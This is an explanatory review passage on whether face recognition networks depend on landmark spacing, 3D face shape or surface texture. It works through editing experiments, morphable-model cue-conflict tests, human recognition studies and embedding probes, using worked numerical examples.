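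The claim that feature differences were "unchanged" also depends on comparing pixel distances with embedding distances, which are on unrelated scales. Suppose feature edits and spacing edits produced pixel distances of 0.010 and 0.012, and embedding distances of 0.010 and 0.030. The network would appear to leave feature differences unchanged and amplify spacing differences. A second network that differed only in scale, with embedding distances half as large (0.005 and 0.015), would appear to suppress feature differences and leave spacing differences almost unchanged. In both networks, spacing edits have 3 times the effect of feature edits in the embedding, compared with 1.2 times in the pixels. This relative increase is the more secure part of the finding.

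Alignment could also explain part of the advantage of spacing over features, and part of the especially large effect of moving the mouth. Strehle and colleagues do not describe how they aligned the images. If software aligned them after the edits, using the usual five landmarks, moving the mouth would have changed the size of the whole face. For example, with Anna's landmarks as the template, if her mouth were moved 3 pixels up in one image and 3 pixels down in another, the aligner would enlarge the first image by 4.5% and shrink the second by 4.5%. Her eyes, nose and jaw would then be about 9% larger in the first image than in the second. Changing her eye separation by 3 pixels in each direction would produce a difference of only about 4%. Replacing her mouth with another of similar width in the same place would hardly affect the alignment.

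Even without these problems, the experiment would show sensitivity, not reliance, because the researchers did not compare the edited faces with other photographs of the same women or apply a threshold. The spacing edits may also have gone beyond the range of real faces. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues found that earlier psychological studies had greatly exaggerated the differences in spacing between people, and an edit large enough for an experimenter to notice might exaggerate them too.

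### Features that people judge consistently

In *Reverse engineering the face space* (2016), Abudarham and Yovel first asked which facial features people can judge reliably. Volunteers rated 100 photographs of white men on 20 features, such as lip thickness, nose size and eye distance. Other volunteers compared the same features in pairs of faces. The researchers took agreement between volunteers as a sign of how well people perceive differences in a feature.

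Volunteers agreed most about lip thickness, with typical correlations between two volunteers of 0.80 for the ratings and 0.75 for the comparisons. The correlations for eye distance were 0.37 and 0.27, and only mouth size had lower agreement overall. But forehead height, the distance from the eyebrows to the hairline, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, so people do not judge all spacing poorly.

Abudarham and Yovel then edited 15 faces. In one version they replaced the five features with the highest agreement (lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness). In another they replaced five with low agreement, including eye distance, face proportion and mouth size. The replacements came from real faces chosen to be as different as possible. Replacing the high-agreement features changed the apparent identity more, so they call these features critical.

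Abudarham, Shkiller and Yovel (2019), in *Critical features for face recognition*, found that the same features also matter for recognising familiar people. After they replaced four or five critical features, viewers could not recognise any of the celebrities in the study.

In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) tested whether networks respond in the same way. They trained an Inception network on 300,000 photographs of 1,000 people, and it reached 96.5% accuracy on LFW. They then compared a photograph of each of 25 people with four others: an unedited photograph of the same person, one with critical features replaced, one with non-critical features replaced, and a photograph of somebody else. Replacing critical features moved the embedding further than replacing non-critical ones. The difference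 was smaller in a network of the same design trained to recognise objects, and a second design gave similar results.

The pixel check is more convincing here than in the experiment by Strehle and colleagues, because the two kinds of edit changed the pixels by about the same amount. These researchers also compared the edited image with a separate photograph of the same person, which is closer to what a recogniser normally does. But like Strehle and colleagues, they did not apply a threshold to the edited faces.

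Abudarham and colleagues also compared the network's 17 layers and found that those responding more strongly to critical than to non-critical features were better at matching faces, with a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of reliance on critical features than it looks, because both the difference in response and matching accuracy increase with depth. Any other property that increased with depth would also be strongly correlated with accuracy.

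These results seem to contradict those of Strehle and colleagues, but the two groups made different comparisons. The non-critical edits changed the size of the mouth and the shape of the nose as well as spacing. The critical edits changed hair and eye colour as well as the shape of features, whereas Strehle and colleagues replaced only the eyes or only the mouth. Abudarham and Yovel did not include the distance between nose and mouth among their 20 features, though it had the largest effect in Strehle and colleagues' experiment. Eye distance is the main spacing measure the studies share. In the non-critical edits it came from real faces, whereas Strehle and colleagues enlarged or reduced it until the change was visible.

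Both sets of results could therefore be correct. A network may respond strongly when a photo is edited to move the mouth by an unusual amount, while ordinary differences in eye distance between people have much less effect than differences in lips, eyebrows and hair. Neither group measured the response to each landmark movement in units of that landmark's natural variation, which would be the fairest comparison.

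### The dispute about human recognition

Burton and colleagues argue that spacing is remarkably unimportant when people recognise somebody they know. They object that spacing theories do not specify which distances people use. They also argue that recognition survives large changes in spacing but can be impaired by changes that preserve it. When experimenters separate a face's shape from its texture, recognition depends mainly on the texture.

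To examine which distances people use, they measured several photographs of three well-known people and found that the distances varied as much between pictures of one person as between people. They add that no research group has found a set of measurements that uniquely identifies a person. But a cue can be useful without being unique. The early geometric systems identified most people in small groups by combining individually weak measurements, so the objection is stronger against a theory based on a few exact distances than against any use of geometry.

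Stretched photographs provide more direct evidence. Burton and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Hole and others in which viewers judged whether faces were familiar. Stretching the photographs to twice their height did not make the viewers slower or less accurate. Sandford, Burton and White (2013), in *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, also sheared and twisted the pictures, and used three-quarter as well as frontal views. Viewers remained accurate in every condition, although the distortions affected their response times.

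One possible reply is that people mentally undo the stretch before they compare the distances. Sandford and Burton (2014), in *Tolerance for distorted faces*, tested something close to this by asking people to correct faces with the wrong ratio of height to width. If recognition depends on remembered proportions, people should do this better for faces they know, but they did not. The average error was 13.4% for familiar faces and 11.9% for unfamiliar ones in the first experiment, and about 8% for both in the second. The same people could restore a square to within about 6%, and in a further experiment familiarity did help with company logos.

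Errors this large would hide much of the variation between faces. Anna's ratio of eye separation to mouth-to-eye height differs from Beth's by 11%, so somebody who restored Anna's photograph with a typical error could give her Beth's proportions. But adjusting a picture is a different task from recognising a face, and people may recognise faces using information that they cannot reproduce with a mouse.

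Another reply in defence of spacing is that it may matter more for unfamiliar faces. Burton and colleagues limit their argument to people the viewer knows, and viewers do notice changes of spacing in photographs of strangers. Camera distance, which alters the spacing, also misled Noyes and Jenkins's volunteers far more often when they did not know the person. Familiarity matters for networks because they usually compare people who were not in their training data. Yet stretching seems to do little harm even with strangers. In *Identity in the spotlight* (2026), Searston and Carragher cite an experiment in which people sorted photographs of unfamiliar faces by identity. Stretching the photographs did not reduce accuracy, but turning them into negatives, which leaves the spacing intact, did.

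Another defence is that people do not process spacing and features separately. When experimenters moved the eyes in faces that people had learned, those people became worse at recognising the nose and mouth too, although neither had moved. If people process spacing and features together, asking which matters more may be the wrong question, because moving the eyes also changes how they see the rest of the face.

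Searston and Carragher tested a more drastic change to the layout. They showed viewers four circular patches of a face, three from one photograph and the fourth from another, and asked whether the fourth belonged to the same person. With the patches in their normal places, viewers were more accurate on famous faces than on unknown ones. Rearranging the three patches removed this advantage, while accuracy on unknown faces stayed about the same. Recognizing familiar faces therefore seems to require the normal layout in this task. But rearranging the patches disrupts the order of the features as well as the distances between them. Searston and Carragher note that both sides of the dispute would predict some harm, because a scrambled face is also unlike anything the viewer has learned about that person's appearance.

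### Predicting how alike two faces look

*Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) compares spacing with other explanations without editing any features. The researchers used a 3D morphable model to generate 232 pairs of faces, and 26 volunteers arranged the pairs on a large touchscreen by how different the two faces looked. The researchers then tested how well 16 measures of difference predicted the arrangement.

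Three of these measures used only geometry: the positions of 30 key points, the distances between them, and the ratios of those distances. All three predicted the judgements poorly compared with the best measures. A network trained on face photographs predicted them best. The distance between the two faces' parameters in the morphable model also did well, as did a model that combines the positions of 68 landmarks with the texture around them. Jozwik and colleagues conclude that people respond to a combination of shape and appearance, not to spacing alone.

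The generated faces differed in texture as well as shape, but the spacing measures used only key points, so they could not capture differences in skin or eyebrows. Jozwik and colleagues also gave every distance or ratio the same weight. Weighting the ratios might have helped, since Kanade's results improved when he dropped the least repeatable measurements.

The success of the face-trained network does not show that it judges faces as people do. All the pictures had the same viewpoint and lighting, and the predictions of the 16 measures were highly correlated, at 0.81 on average. A network trained on objects also did well, as did a simple summary of edges. Many different calculations can therefore produce nearly the same ranking of these pairs. The network might use spacing in combination with other information, or hardly use it at all.

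### What stretched faces could reveal about a network

Published tests of stretching on face-trained networks are hard to find, although such a test would be easy to run. The nearest is in *Learning Perspective Undistortion of Portraits* (2019), which describes a program that corrects perspective distortion in close-up photographs. The researchers used OpenFace, an open-source recogniser, to compare simulated close-ups with pictures of faces rendered from 1.6 m. Correcting the distortion improved verification, which suggests that the distortion had harmed recognition. But perspective is not a uniform stretch, and it can also hide the sides of the face, so the benefit may not have come from restoring the spacing.

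How to interpret a stretching test would depend on which proportions the stretch changes. Doubling the height of Anna's photograph would halve her ratio of eye separation to mouth-to-eye height, from 0.90 to 0.45, which is more than four times the difference between her and Beth. But it would not change any ratio of two horizontal distances or of two vertical ones. Her mouth would still be 0.78 times as wide as her eye separation, and the tip of her nose would still be halfway in height between her eyes and her mouth.

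If a network recognised stretched faces as well as normal ones, it could not depend on the ratio of horizontal to vertical distances in the input image. It could still use ratios between distances in the same direction, which stretching preserves. It might also have learned to correct the stretch internally, particularly if its training included randomly stretched images. If the test photographs were sharp, it might recognise the faces from texture alone.

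The result would also depend on the alignment method. Ordinary alignment cannot undo a stretch. With Anna's normal layout as the template, it would shrink the stretched photograph by 43%, leaving her eyes about 21 pixels apart instead of 36 and her mouth about 46 pixels below them instead of 40. An affine alignment would restore the original proportions completely. The network would then receive an almost normal face, so a good result would not show whether the network itself tolerates stretching.

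A bad result would also be ambiguous, because stretching changes the features as well as their spacing. It turns round irises into ovals and lengthens the nose, and it makes the face look unlike most photographs in a training set. Researchers could separate these effects by stretching the layout of the face while keeping each eye, the nose and the mouth at its original shape, then stretching the features while keeping the original layout. The skin between the features would still have to stretch in both versions.

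## Separating face shape from surface texture

Editing a photograph rarely changes only one cue, but researchers can avoid this problem by generating faces with software that stores shape and texture as separate sets of numbers. They can then combine one person's face shape with another person's texture and test which one a network's scores depend on more.

Results conflict on whether face recognition networks rely more on shape or texture. A network trained on generated faces recognised people by their texture almost regardless of their shape. Another network trained on faces relied on shape slightly more often than on texture, and four current recognisers tended to favour texture. The studies differ in how much the faces varied in shape and in texture, and this difference is enough to reverse the result for a single network.

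### How a 3D morphable model makes a face

The usual tool for separating shape from texture is the 3D morphable model, which Blanz and Vetter introduced in 1999. Egger, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *3D Morphable Face Models*, explain that it rests on two ideas. First, the model represents every face with the same set of numbered points, each marking the same place on every face. If point 8,000 is the tip of one person's nose, it is the tip of everyone else's too. Second, the model keeps shape, colour, and the effects of lighting and camera separate.

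The numbering makes averaging faces meaningful, because the point halfway between two nose tips is again a nose tip. The older eigenface method instead took weighted sums of whole pictures. As Egger and colleagues point out, gradually changing the weights makes parts of the face fade in and out instead of moving, so no single weight controls the distance between the eyes.

The first publicly available model was the Basel Face Model of 2009. According to *Highly Accurate and Fully Automatic 3D Head Pose Estimation*, it comes from 3D scans of 100 men and 100 women and has 53,490 points. It builds a face with two formulas:

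shape = s̄ + Σ αᵢ σᵢ sᵢ

texture = t̄ + Σ βᵢ τᵢ tᵢ

The list s̄ holds the average 3D position of every point. Each component sᵢ is a pattern in which many points move together, for instance a jaw that widens as the nose gets longer. σᵢ is the component's standard deviation among the scanned people, and αᵢ is how many standard deviations this person is from the average on that component. The second formula describes the red, green and blue values of every point in the same way. Shape and texture have 199 components each, because 200 scans can differ from their average in at most 199 independent ways.

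Suppose one shape component moves each eye outwards by 0.8 mm per standard deviation. If Anna's value for this component is −1 and Beth's is 1.5, the component alone puts each of Beth's eyes 2 mm further out than Anna's. Replacing all 199 of Anna's shape values with Beth's moves every point on Anna's face to its position on Beth's, but leaves the colour of each point unchanged.

The two formulas share no terms, so the software can combine any shape with any texture. Real faces are less free. Men tend to have both larger jaws and darker stubble, and a careless swap could put stubble on a woman's jaw. A research group in Glasgow uses a model that reduces this problem. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, describe how it first estimates the average shape and texture for each sex, age and ethnicity, and then finds components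 only for the individual differences that remain:

shape = average for this sex, age and ethnicity + individual differences

Researchers can then swap or vary the individual part while keeping the rest fixed.

### Shape is more than landmark positions

To turn the model into a picture, the software has to light it. In the simplest case, where the surface is matte, the brightness of a point is its colour multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the light. If the side of Anna's nose faces 40 degrees away from the light, it appears at 77% of full brightness. If her nose were narrower and steeper, so that its side faced 50 degrees away, it would appear at 64%. The skin there would be about a sixth darker, although the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes and mouth may not have moved.

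In a frontal photograph taken from far away, moving a point towards the camera does not change where it appears. Deeper eye sockets or a more prominent nose therefore leave the frontal landmarks in place and alter only the shading and shadows. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) similarly points out that many tests of object shape have concentrated on the outline, although shading, attached shadows and contours inside the object also convey shape.

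A network that responds to a swap of 3D shape may therefore be responding to shading. Repeating the swap under purely ambient light could test this, because such light reaches every point equally, so each point shows its own colour whichever way it faces. Any part of the response that disappeared would have come from shading. The rest could still come from the outline of the face or the size of the nose rather than from the spacing of the landmarks.

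Texture also contains some geometric information. A morphable model represents an eyebrow as a patch of dark points, so a thicker or slightly higher eyebrow can be partly or wholly a change of texture, but a landmark detector would record it as moved eyebrow points. The colours a scanner records can also include faint shadows cast by the person's nose and brow. The swap cleanly separates the model's shape and texture parameters, but these do not correspond exactly to landmark positions and everything else.

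### Cue-conflict tests

A cue-conflict test combines one cue from each of two sources and checks which cue has more effect on the network's answer. For two people, Anna and Beth, researchers would generate one face with Anna's shape and Beth's texture and another with Beth's shape and Anna's texture, then compare both with a picture of Anna. If the face with Anna's texture gets the higher similarity score, texture affected the result more than shape did.

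The method became well known through object recognition. Geirhos and colleagues reported the original experiments in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. The researchers took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, and used a program to repaint one picture in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks they tested had correctly classified the source pictures, so the results could not be explained by a failure to recognise the originals.

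Humans nearly always named the shape. The networks usually named the texture, in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases depending on their design, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). These percentages leave out every image for which the answer was neither of the two. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, then

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

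*3DB* (2021) is closer to the face experiments because it describes a test on rendered 3D objects. The researchers covered eight objects with seven kinds of animal skin. The network then misclassified 90–95% of the images it had classified correctly with the original surface, and its answers usually fitted the new surface better than the object's shape.

These findings don't establish whether face recognition networks rely on shape or texture. Elephant skin has a texture that repeats across an image, so any small patch of it identifies the animal. Human skin is much the same from one person to the next. People's faces differ on the surface mostly in the colouring of particular places, such as the eyebrows, lips and irises, and a network that uses these also has to find them.

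### Networks trained on generated faces

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, trained a 10-layer ResNet to identify 2,000 people generated by the Glasgow model. They rendered each person at three ages, with seven expressions, from 25 angles and under 25 lighting directions, which gave about 26 million images. They trained the network on 60% of the images, and it identified the right person in over 99.9% of the rest.

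The researchers then picked two of the 2,000 people and randomly changed the numbers that defined either the shape or the texture of each face. The changes were 0.8 times as large as the numbers that defined the person. Across 10,000 variations of each kind, the network recognised both people every time when only the shape changed, but its accuracy dropped by about 55% when only the texture changed. Xu and colleagues say that humans do the opposite, seeing the altered shapes as slightly different people and the altered textures as the same person.

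Next they made the shape changes five times as large as the variation that defines an identity, again without changing the texture. Many of the resulting faces were grotesque, but the network still gave the original name to 97% of one person's altered faces and 94% of the other's.

The extreme test is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the network had to choose one of 2,000 names. To be labelled Anna, a distorted face with Anna's exact skin only had to resemble her more than it resembled any of the other 1,999 people. A recogniser that requires a minimum similarity between embeddings might have rejected many of the same faces.

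The network was sensitive to face shape, but in the milder test this sensitivity never changed its answer. Xu and colleagues measured the mutual information between each point's position and the network's output for the correct person, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. For one person, the output varied with the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and for the other with the shape of the cheeks.

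The network's training may explain why texture mattered so much more than shape. In the generated faces it was trained on, expressions and head movements repeatedly changed each person's visible shape, while skin colouring changed only with age and lighting. In real photographs, make-up, suntan, stubble and the camera's colour settings also alter texture, so a network trained on generated faces can rely on texture far more than real photographs would justify. Two identities are also a very small sample, particularly since the shape and texture features that mattered differed between them.

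Three years later, Daube and colleagues trained five networks on images from the same kind of model. All five used the same ResNet design to turn an image into an embedding, but each was trained on a different task. The first learned to place images of the same person close together, and the second learned to identify which of the 2,004 people in the data an image showed. The third learned to classify identity along with sex, age, expression, viewing angle and so on. The other two were autoencoders, which rebuild an image from its embedding. One rebuilt the original image, and the other rebuilt a frontal view of the same face, whatever the angle of the input.

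Daube et al. wanted to know which network most resembled human perception. Fourteen people saw six random faces at a time, picked the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the similarity from 1 to 6. Each person did this 7,200 times, across four colleagues. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings with linear formulas, using the model's shape numbers, its texture numbers, or a network's embedding.

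Of the shape and texture numbers, only the shape numbers predicted the ratings. Both autoencoders predicted the ratings about as well as the shape numbers did, and the three networks trained on identity or other categories did worse. Daube and colleagues also used the embeddings to estimate the 3D position of each point on the face. The errors were largest for the network that learned to place images of the same person together, smaller for the two classifiers, and smallest for the autoencoders. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to tell people apart by a few isolated features, without representing the whole face.

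This fits the 2018 result, but it is only indirect evidence about what recognisers use. An autoencoder has to keep the shape of a face to redraw it, so its lower errors are expected. The network with the largest errors also had an embedding of only 64 numbers, compared with 512 for the others. The ratings measure how people see faces, not which cue determines a network's answers.

The human result is odd in itself, because Burton and colleagues had concluded that people recognise familiar faces mainly by texture. But the Glasgow participants were judging how much strangers resembled a colleague, not recognising the colleague. The strangers all had the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, and their generated skin may have differed too little to affect the ratings.

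### Tests on other face recognisers

Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used the Basel model to generate trios of faces, each with a target and two alternatives that differed in shape or texture by various amounts. People chose the alternative that looked more like the target. For the network, an Inception-ResNet, the researchers selected the alternative whose output correlated more strongly with the target's. This correlation is the cosine between the two outputs after subtracting each one's own average.

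| View of the alternatives | Humans went by shape | Network went by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal, like the target | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| Turned by 22.5 degrees | 60.07% | 58.3% |

With no preference, the figure would be 50%. The network therefore matched faces by shape more often than by texture, which it used in about two trios out of five. Turning the heads weakened the human preference much more than the network's.

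Strehle and Tong also found that the shape biases of humans and the network were correlated, at 0.51 for frontal faces and 0.46 for turned ones, which they take as a significant correspondence. Some of this correlation may come from the faces themselves. If a trio contains a large difference in shape and a tiny one in texture, almost any observer will respond to the shape, including a program that only compares pixels. Comparing human biases with those of such a program would show how much of the correlation is specific to the network.

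The result agrees with that from the earlier hand-edited photographs, in which changing the spacing separated embeddings more than changing the features did. Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Shape vs. Texture*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four state-of-the-art recognisers on generated pairs of faces, swapping shape and texture between identities. They compared how each recogniser responded to a face with the right texture but the wrong shape and to one with the right shape but the wrong texture. They report that the recognisers tended to favour texture, so the effect may be small or have exceptions.

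They also covered one region of the face at a time and mapped how the recognisers' responses changed, to find which regions mattered. The region around the eyes mattered most when recognition was based on texture, while the effect was spread more evenly over the face when recognition was based on shape.

One would expect texture to matter in the eye region, because the eyebrows, lashes and irises have strong contrast and differ between people, and alignment puts the eyes in nearly the same place in every image. Abudarham and colleagues' critical features included eyebrow thickness, eye colour and eye shape. The even spread for shape is more relevant to landmarks. If the recognisers used shape mainly through the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, covering those parts should have mattered more than covering the cheeks or forehead. This suggests that shading and the overall form of the face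 also contribute. However, covering a region is a crude method, because the patch hides shape and texture together and the recogniser's input does not normally include faces with patches on them.

Researchers can also treat shape and texture separately in real photographs. *Decoupling texture blending and shape warping in face morphing* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2019) takes this approach to study how recognisers respond to each cue in blended faces.

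### Why the face studies disagree

The simplest explanation is the size of the differences. Suppose a network's score against a picture of Anna starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 for each unit of difference in shape and 0.06 for each unit in texture, so the network is more sensitive to texture. Anna and Beth differ by 5 units in each. A face with Anna's shape and Beth's texture scores 1 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.70, and a face with Beth's shape and Anna's texture scores higher, at 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80.

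Now suppose the researchers exaggerate Beth's face, so that its shape differs from Anna's by 10 units, and leave the textures alone.

| Difference in shape | Difference in texture | Score with Anna's shape | Score with Anna's texture | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Texture |
| 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Shape |

The same network now appears to have the opposite bias. This network chooses by shape whenever the difference in shape is more than 1.5 times the difference in texture. A percentage such as 60.4% therefore depends on the set of faces as well as the network, and a different mixture of trios could have given 40%.

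The same thing happens in real experiments on objects. In Geirhos's images, the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background to white and left the object unchanged. The measured shape bias rose steadily for every network. With a completely white background, the vision transformers classified by shape 70–80% of the time, and one ResNet-50 almost always did.

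It is hard to say how to compare differences in shape and texture fairly. Standard deviations in a morphable model are a reasonable start, because they reflect how much the scanned people vary. Jozwik and colleagues found that distances in such a model predict quite well how different two faces look to people. But Xu and colleagues changed the shape and texture parameters by equal relative amounts, which does not guarantee equal changes in the picture. Scans also record head size, so two generated people may differ in shape largely because one head is bigger. Alignment removes most of that difference before the image reaches a recogniser.

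Rendering could bias the result in either direction. A morphable model built from 200 people, with one colour per point, produces rather smooth skin. It omits most freckles, pores and fine wrinkles, and usually the hair. A network that uses such details in photographs would find little texture to use in the generated faces, and might rely on shape instead. That could have contributed to Strehle and Tong's result. It would not have affected Xu and colleagues' network in the same way, because that network was trained only on this kind of skin.

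The networks also differ. One had ten layers and was trained on 2,000 artificial people. Strehle and Tong used a 2017 design, and Plesko and colleagues tested current models. Because each study used a different set of faces, these results can't show how much the choice of network matters. Running all the networks on the same images would be an easy way to find out.

Finally, counting choices between two alternatives gives a tiny difference in score the same weight as a large one. Suppose there are 100 trios in which each alternative shares one cue with the target. The face with the target's shape scores 0.01 higher in 60 of them, and the face with the target's texture scores 0.10 higher in the other 40. Counting choices gives a shape bias of 60%, but averaging the score differences gives texture an advantage of (40 × 0.10 − 60 × 0.01)/100 = 0.034. Strehle and Tong's result and that of Plesko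 and colleagues could therefore both hold for the same network. Neither method measures whether a recogniser would make a mistake.

### Which cue wins and which cue recognition depends on

Research on object recognition has increasingly separated a network's preference between shape and texture from its reliance on each, which the original texture-bias experiment did not do. A cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue the network follows when the two disagree, but not reliance. Shape and texture don't conflict in ordinary photographs, since a cat has cat fur and a person's face has that person's skin.

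Preference scores also have problems, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both cues ten times as often. A network's shape bias may also rise only because it has become worse at recognising texture.

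They also found that many of the images were hard to recognise. When 88 volunteers classified single cues from the original collection, their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Networks and humans may rely on shape in some images because the texture is unrecognisable, and the reverse happens when the texture obscures the outline.

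The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the benchmark counts only the most probable answer on a much shorter list. If a network's top three labels are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not on the list, the benchmark records "cat". With all labels allowed, the networks tested by Kim, Lee and colleagues named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. By the formula above, the same networks have a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the short list, on the same images. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose showing each cue in separate images and recording how high the correct label ranks among all labels. This gives separate sensitivities for shape and texture instead of a single ratio. Face researchers could do much the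 same by reporting how far the score falls for each cue, as well as which cue prevails.

Burgert and colleagues shuffled small patches of each image or smoothed away its fine texture, instead of using conflicting images. They concluded from the results described earlier that standard networks rely mainly on local shape. Shuffling also reduced human accuracy the most, but humans kept 76% of their accuracy, compared with 28% for a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness came largely from the training, not the network's design.

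Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) dispute this revision in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They object that shuffling patches may destroy more information than smoothing does, so a big loss of accuracy could reflect damage to the image rather than the network's reliance on shape. Measuring how much the edges have changed does not solve this, because shifting a picture of a cat sideways by five pixels gives it a very poor score even though the cat is still easy to recognize.

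Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated the damage without using the networks under test. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements of its local patterns and calculated

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

The ratio J is the object-recognition counterpart of the variance between people divided by the variance within one person. The damage done by an alteration is the fraction by which it lowers J, or 1 − J(altered)/J(original). If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25.

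They suppressed texture by blurring images, and shape by smoothly displacing the points of a grid, which distorts an image much as a landmark warp does. When the two changes were estimated to do equal damage, all five of the convolutional networks (networks that scan the image with small filters) they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

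Jiang and colleagues both matched the damage and replaced the shuffling with a gentler distortion, so either change could have caused the reversal. Their damage measure could also overstate the effect of the distortion if the measurements chosen for it react more strongly to displaced patterns than a good recogniser would. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are texture-biased by design and that more data will not fix this. Object recognition researchers have thus not agreed on an answer, even though they have run far more experiments than anyone has on faces.

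Among the face studies, Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring reliance by disturbing one cue at a time and counting the wrong decisions, although they tested only two artificial people. Strehle and Tong measured preference by setting the two cues against each other, as Plesko and colleagues did with their swaps. Trãn and colleagues found similar accuracies for shape numbers and texture numbers on LFW, which shows what information those numbers contain but not whether an ordinary recogniser uses it. *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint about that, as it found that networks trained on photographs hardly transferred to a task based on face geometry alone.

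A morphable model would make it fairly easy to test how much a recogniser relies on face shape. Researchers could generate many pictures of several hundred people, then shrink everyone's shape coefficients towards zero, so that all the faces approach the average shape but keep their own skin texture. They would record how many genuine pairs the recogniser still accepts at a fixed false accept rate, then repeat the test with the texture coefficients. To make the two tests comparable, they could shrink each set until a simple reference method that uses all the coefficients lost the same amount of separation between people. The results would apply only to faces with the smooth skin that the model can draw.

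## What can be read about landmark positions from an embedding

Researchers can look for landmark positions in an embedding, without altering faces, by using small models to predict the positions from it. These predictions are more accurate than guessing the average face's positions, but much of what the models recover is probably head pose. Nobody seems to have tested whether matching depends on the rest.

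### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of an image from its embedding alone. Researchers first freeze the recogniser so that its internal settings cannot adapt to the new task. They pass many photographs through it and store the embeddings. A landmark detector supplies the coordinates for each photograph, and the probe learns to predict them. The simplest probe uses a linear formula for each coordinate:

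predicted coordinate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₅₁₂e₅₁₂ + c

Here e₁ to e₅₁₂ are the entries of the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. A small neural network is a more flexible probe.

The researchers then measure the probe's error on new photographs. All faces have much the same layout, so a program that always guessed the average positions would also come fairly close. Only the improvement over that guess is evidence that the embedding contains information about a face's landmark positions.

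The photographs used to test a probe should also show people who were not in its training data. Suppose a recogniser identified Anna only by her freckles. A probe trained on some of her photographs could learn to associate embeddings like hers with a certain eye separation, then predict it correctly for her other photographs, even if the recogniser never used eye separation.

### Landmarks from two recognisers

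Li, Smith and Huber (2023), in *ID2image*, trained such probes on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They located 68 landmarks on each face with the detector dlib, then trained a small neural network to predict all 136 coordinates from the embeddings of one of two recognisers, VGGFace2 or ArcFace. For comparison, they trained another network to predict the landmarks directly from the image. They used 188,000 photographs for training and 15,000 for testing, but do not say whether any person appears in both sets.

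| Basis of the prediction | Average error, as a share of the distance between the eyes | Reduction compared with the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Average face | 11% | – |
| VGGFace2 embedding | 9.3% | 15% |
| Image | 8.2% | 25% |
| ArcFace embedding | 7.3% | 34% |

Both embeddings therefore contain information about where the landmarks are. An embedding cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture does, so the image network must have performed well below what is possible, which makes the comparison with it less impressive. That network had only seven layers, and dlib would have had an error of 0%, since its output served as the correct answer.

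The larger problem is that these are positions in one particular photograph. Li and colleagues note that the recovered landmarks "clearly reconstruct pose", which has nothing to do with identity. A 20-degree turn of the head moves the nose tip sideways by roughly a sixth of the distance between the eyes, so a probe that recovered only the head angle could predict the landmarks much more accurately than the average face does. Expression could also help, since other probes in the study detected whether the person was smiling with 91.0% accuracy from VGGFace2 embeddings and 81.7% from ArcFace embeddings, compared with 50.4% for always giving the more common answer.

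### Taking pose and expression out

One remedy is to train the probe only on frontal faces with neutral expressions. Cole, Belanger and colleagues (2017) did this in *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* to draw a standard portrait from any photograph of a person. They kept a FaceNet recogniser frozen and trained a decoder on features from a layer shortly before the final output. From 2.6 million photographs, they selected about 12,000 in which the head was turned or tilted by no more than 5 degrees. They then removed in-plane rotation, scaled every face to the same eye separation, and averaged the photographs of each person. The decoder predicts landmarks and texture separately, and it cannot learn to reproduce pose because its training targets barely vary in pose.

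Another approach predicts the shape of a person's face at rest from photographs in any pose. Zielonka, Bolkart and Thies (2022), in *Towards Metrical Reconstruction of Human Faces*, combined 3D scans of 2,315 people with ordinary photographs of them. Their system, MICA, predicts the neutral face in a 3D morphable model from ArcFace features. It reduced the average error on a standard benchmark by 15% compared with earlier methods, and by 24% when the benchmark also counted errors in absolute size. Some of those earlier methods had done worse on absolute size than simply predicting the average face.

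MICA is good evidence that a network trained for recognition is a useful starting point for estimating face shape. But it doesn't cleanly test what the original embedding contains, because Zielonka and colleagues retrained the last three blocks of the recogniser. Those blocks may have learned to preserve geometry that the original embedding left out.

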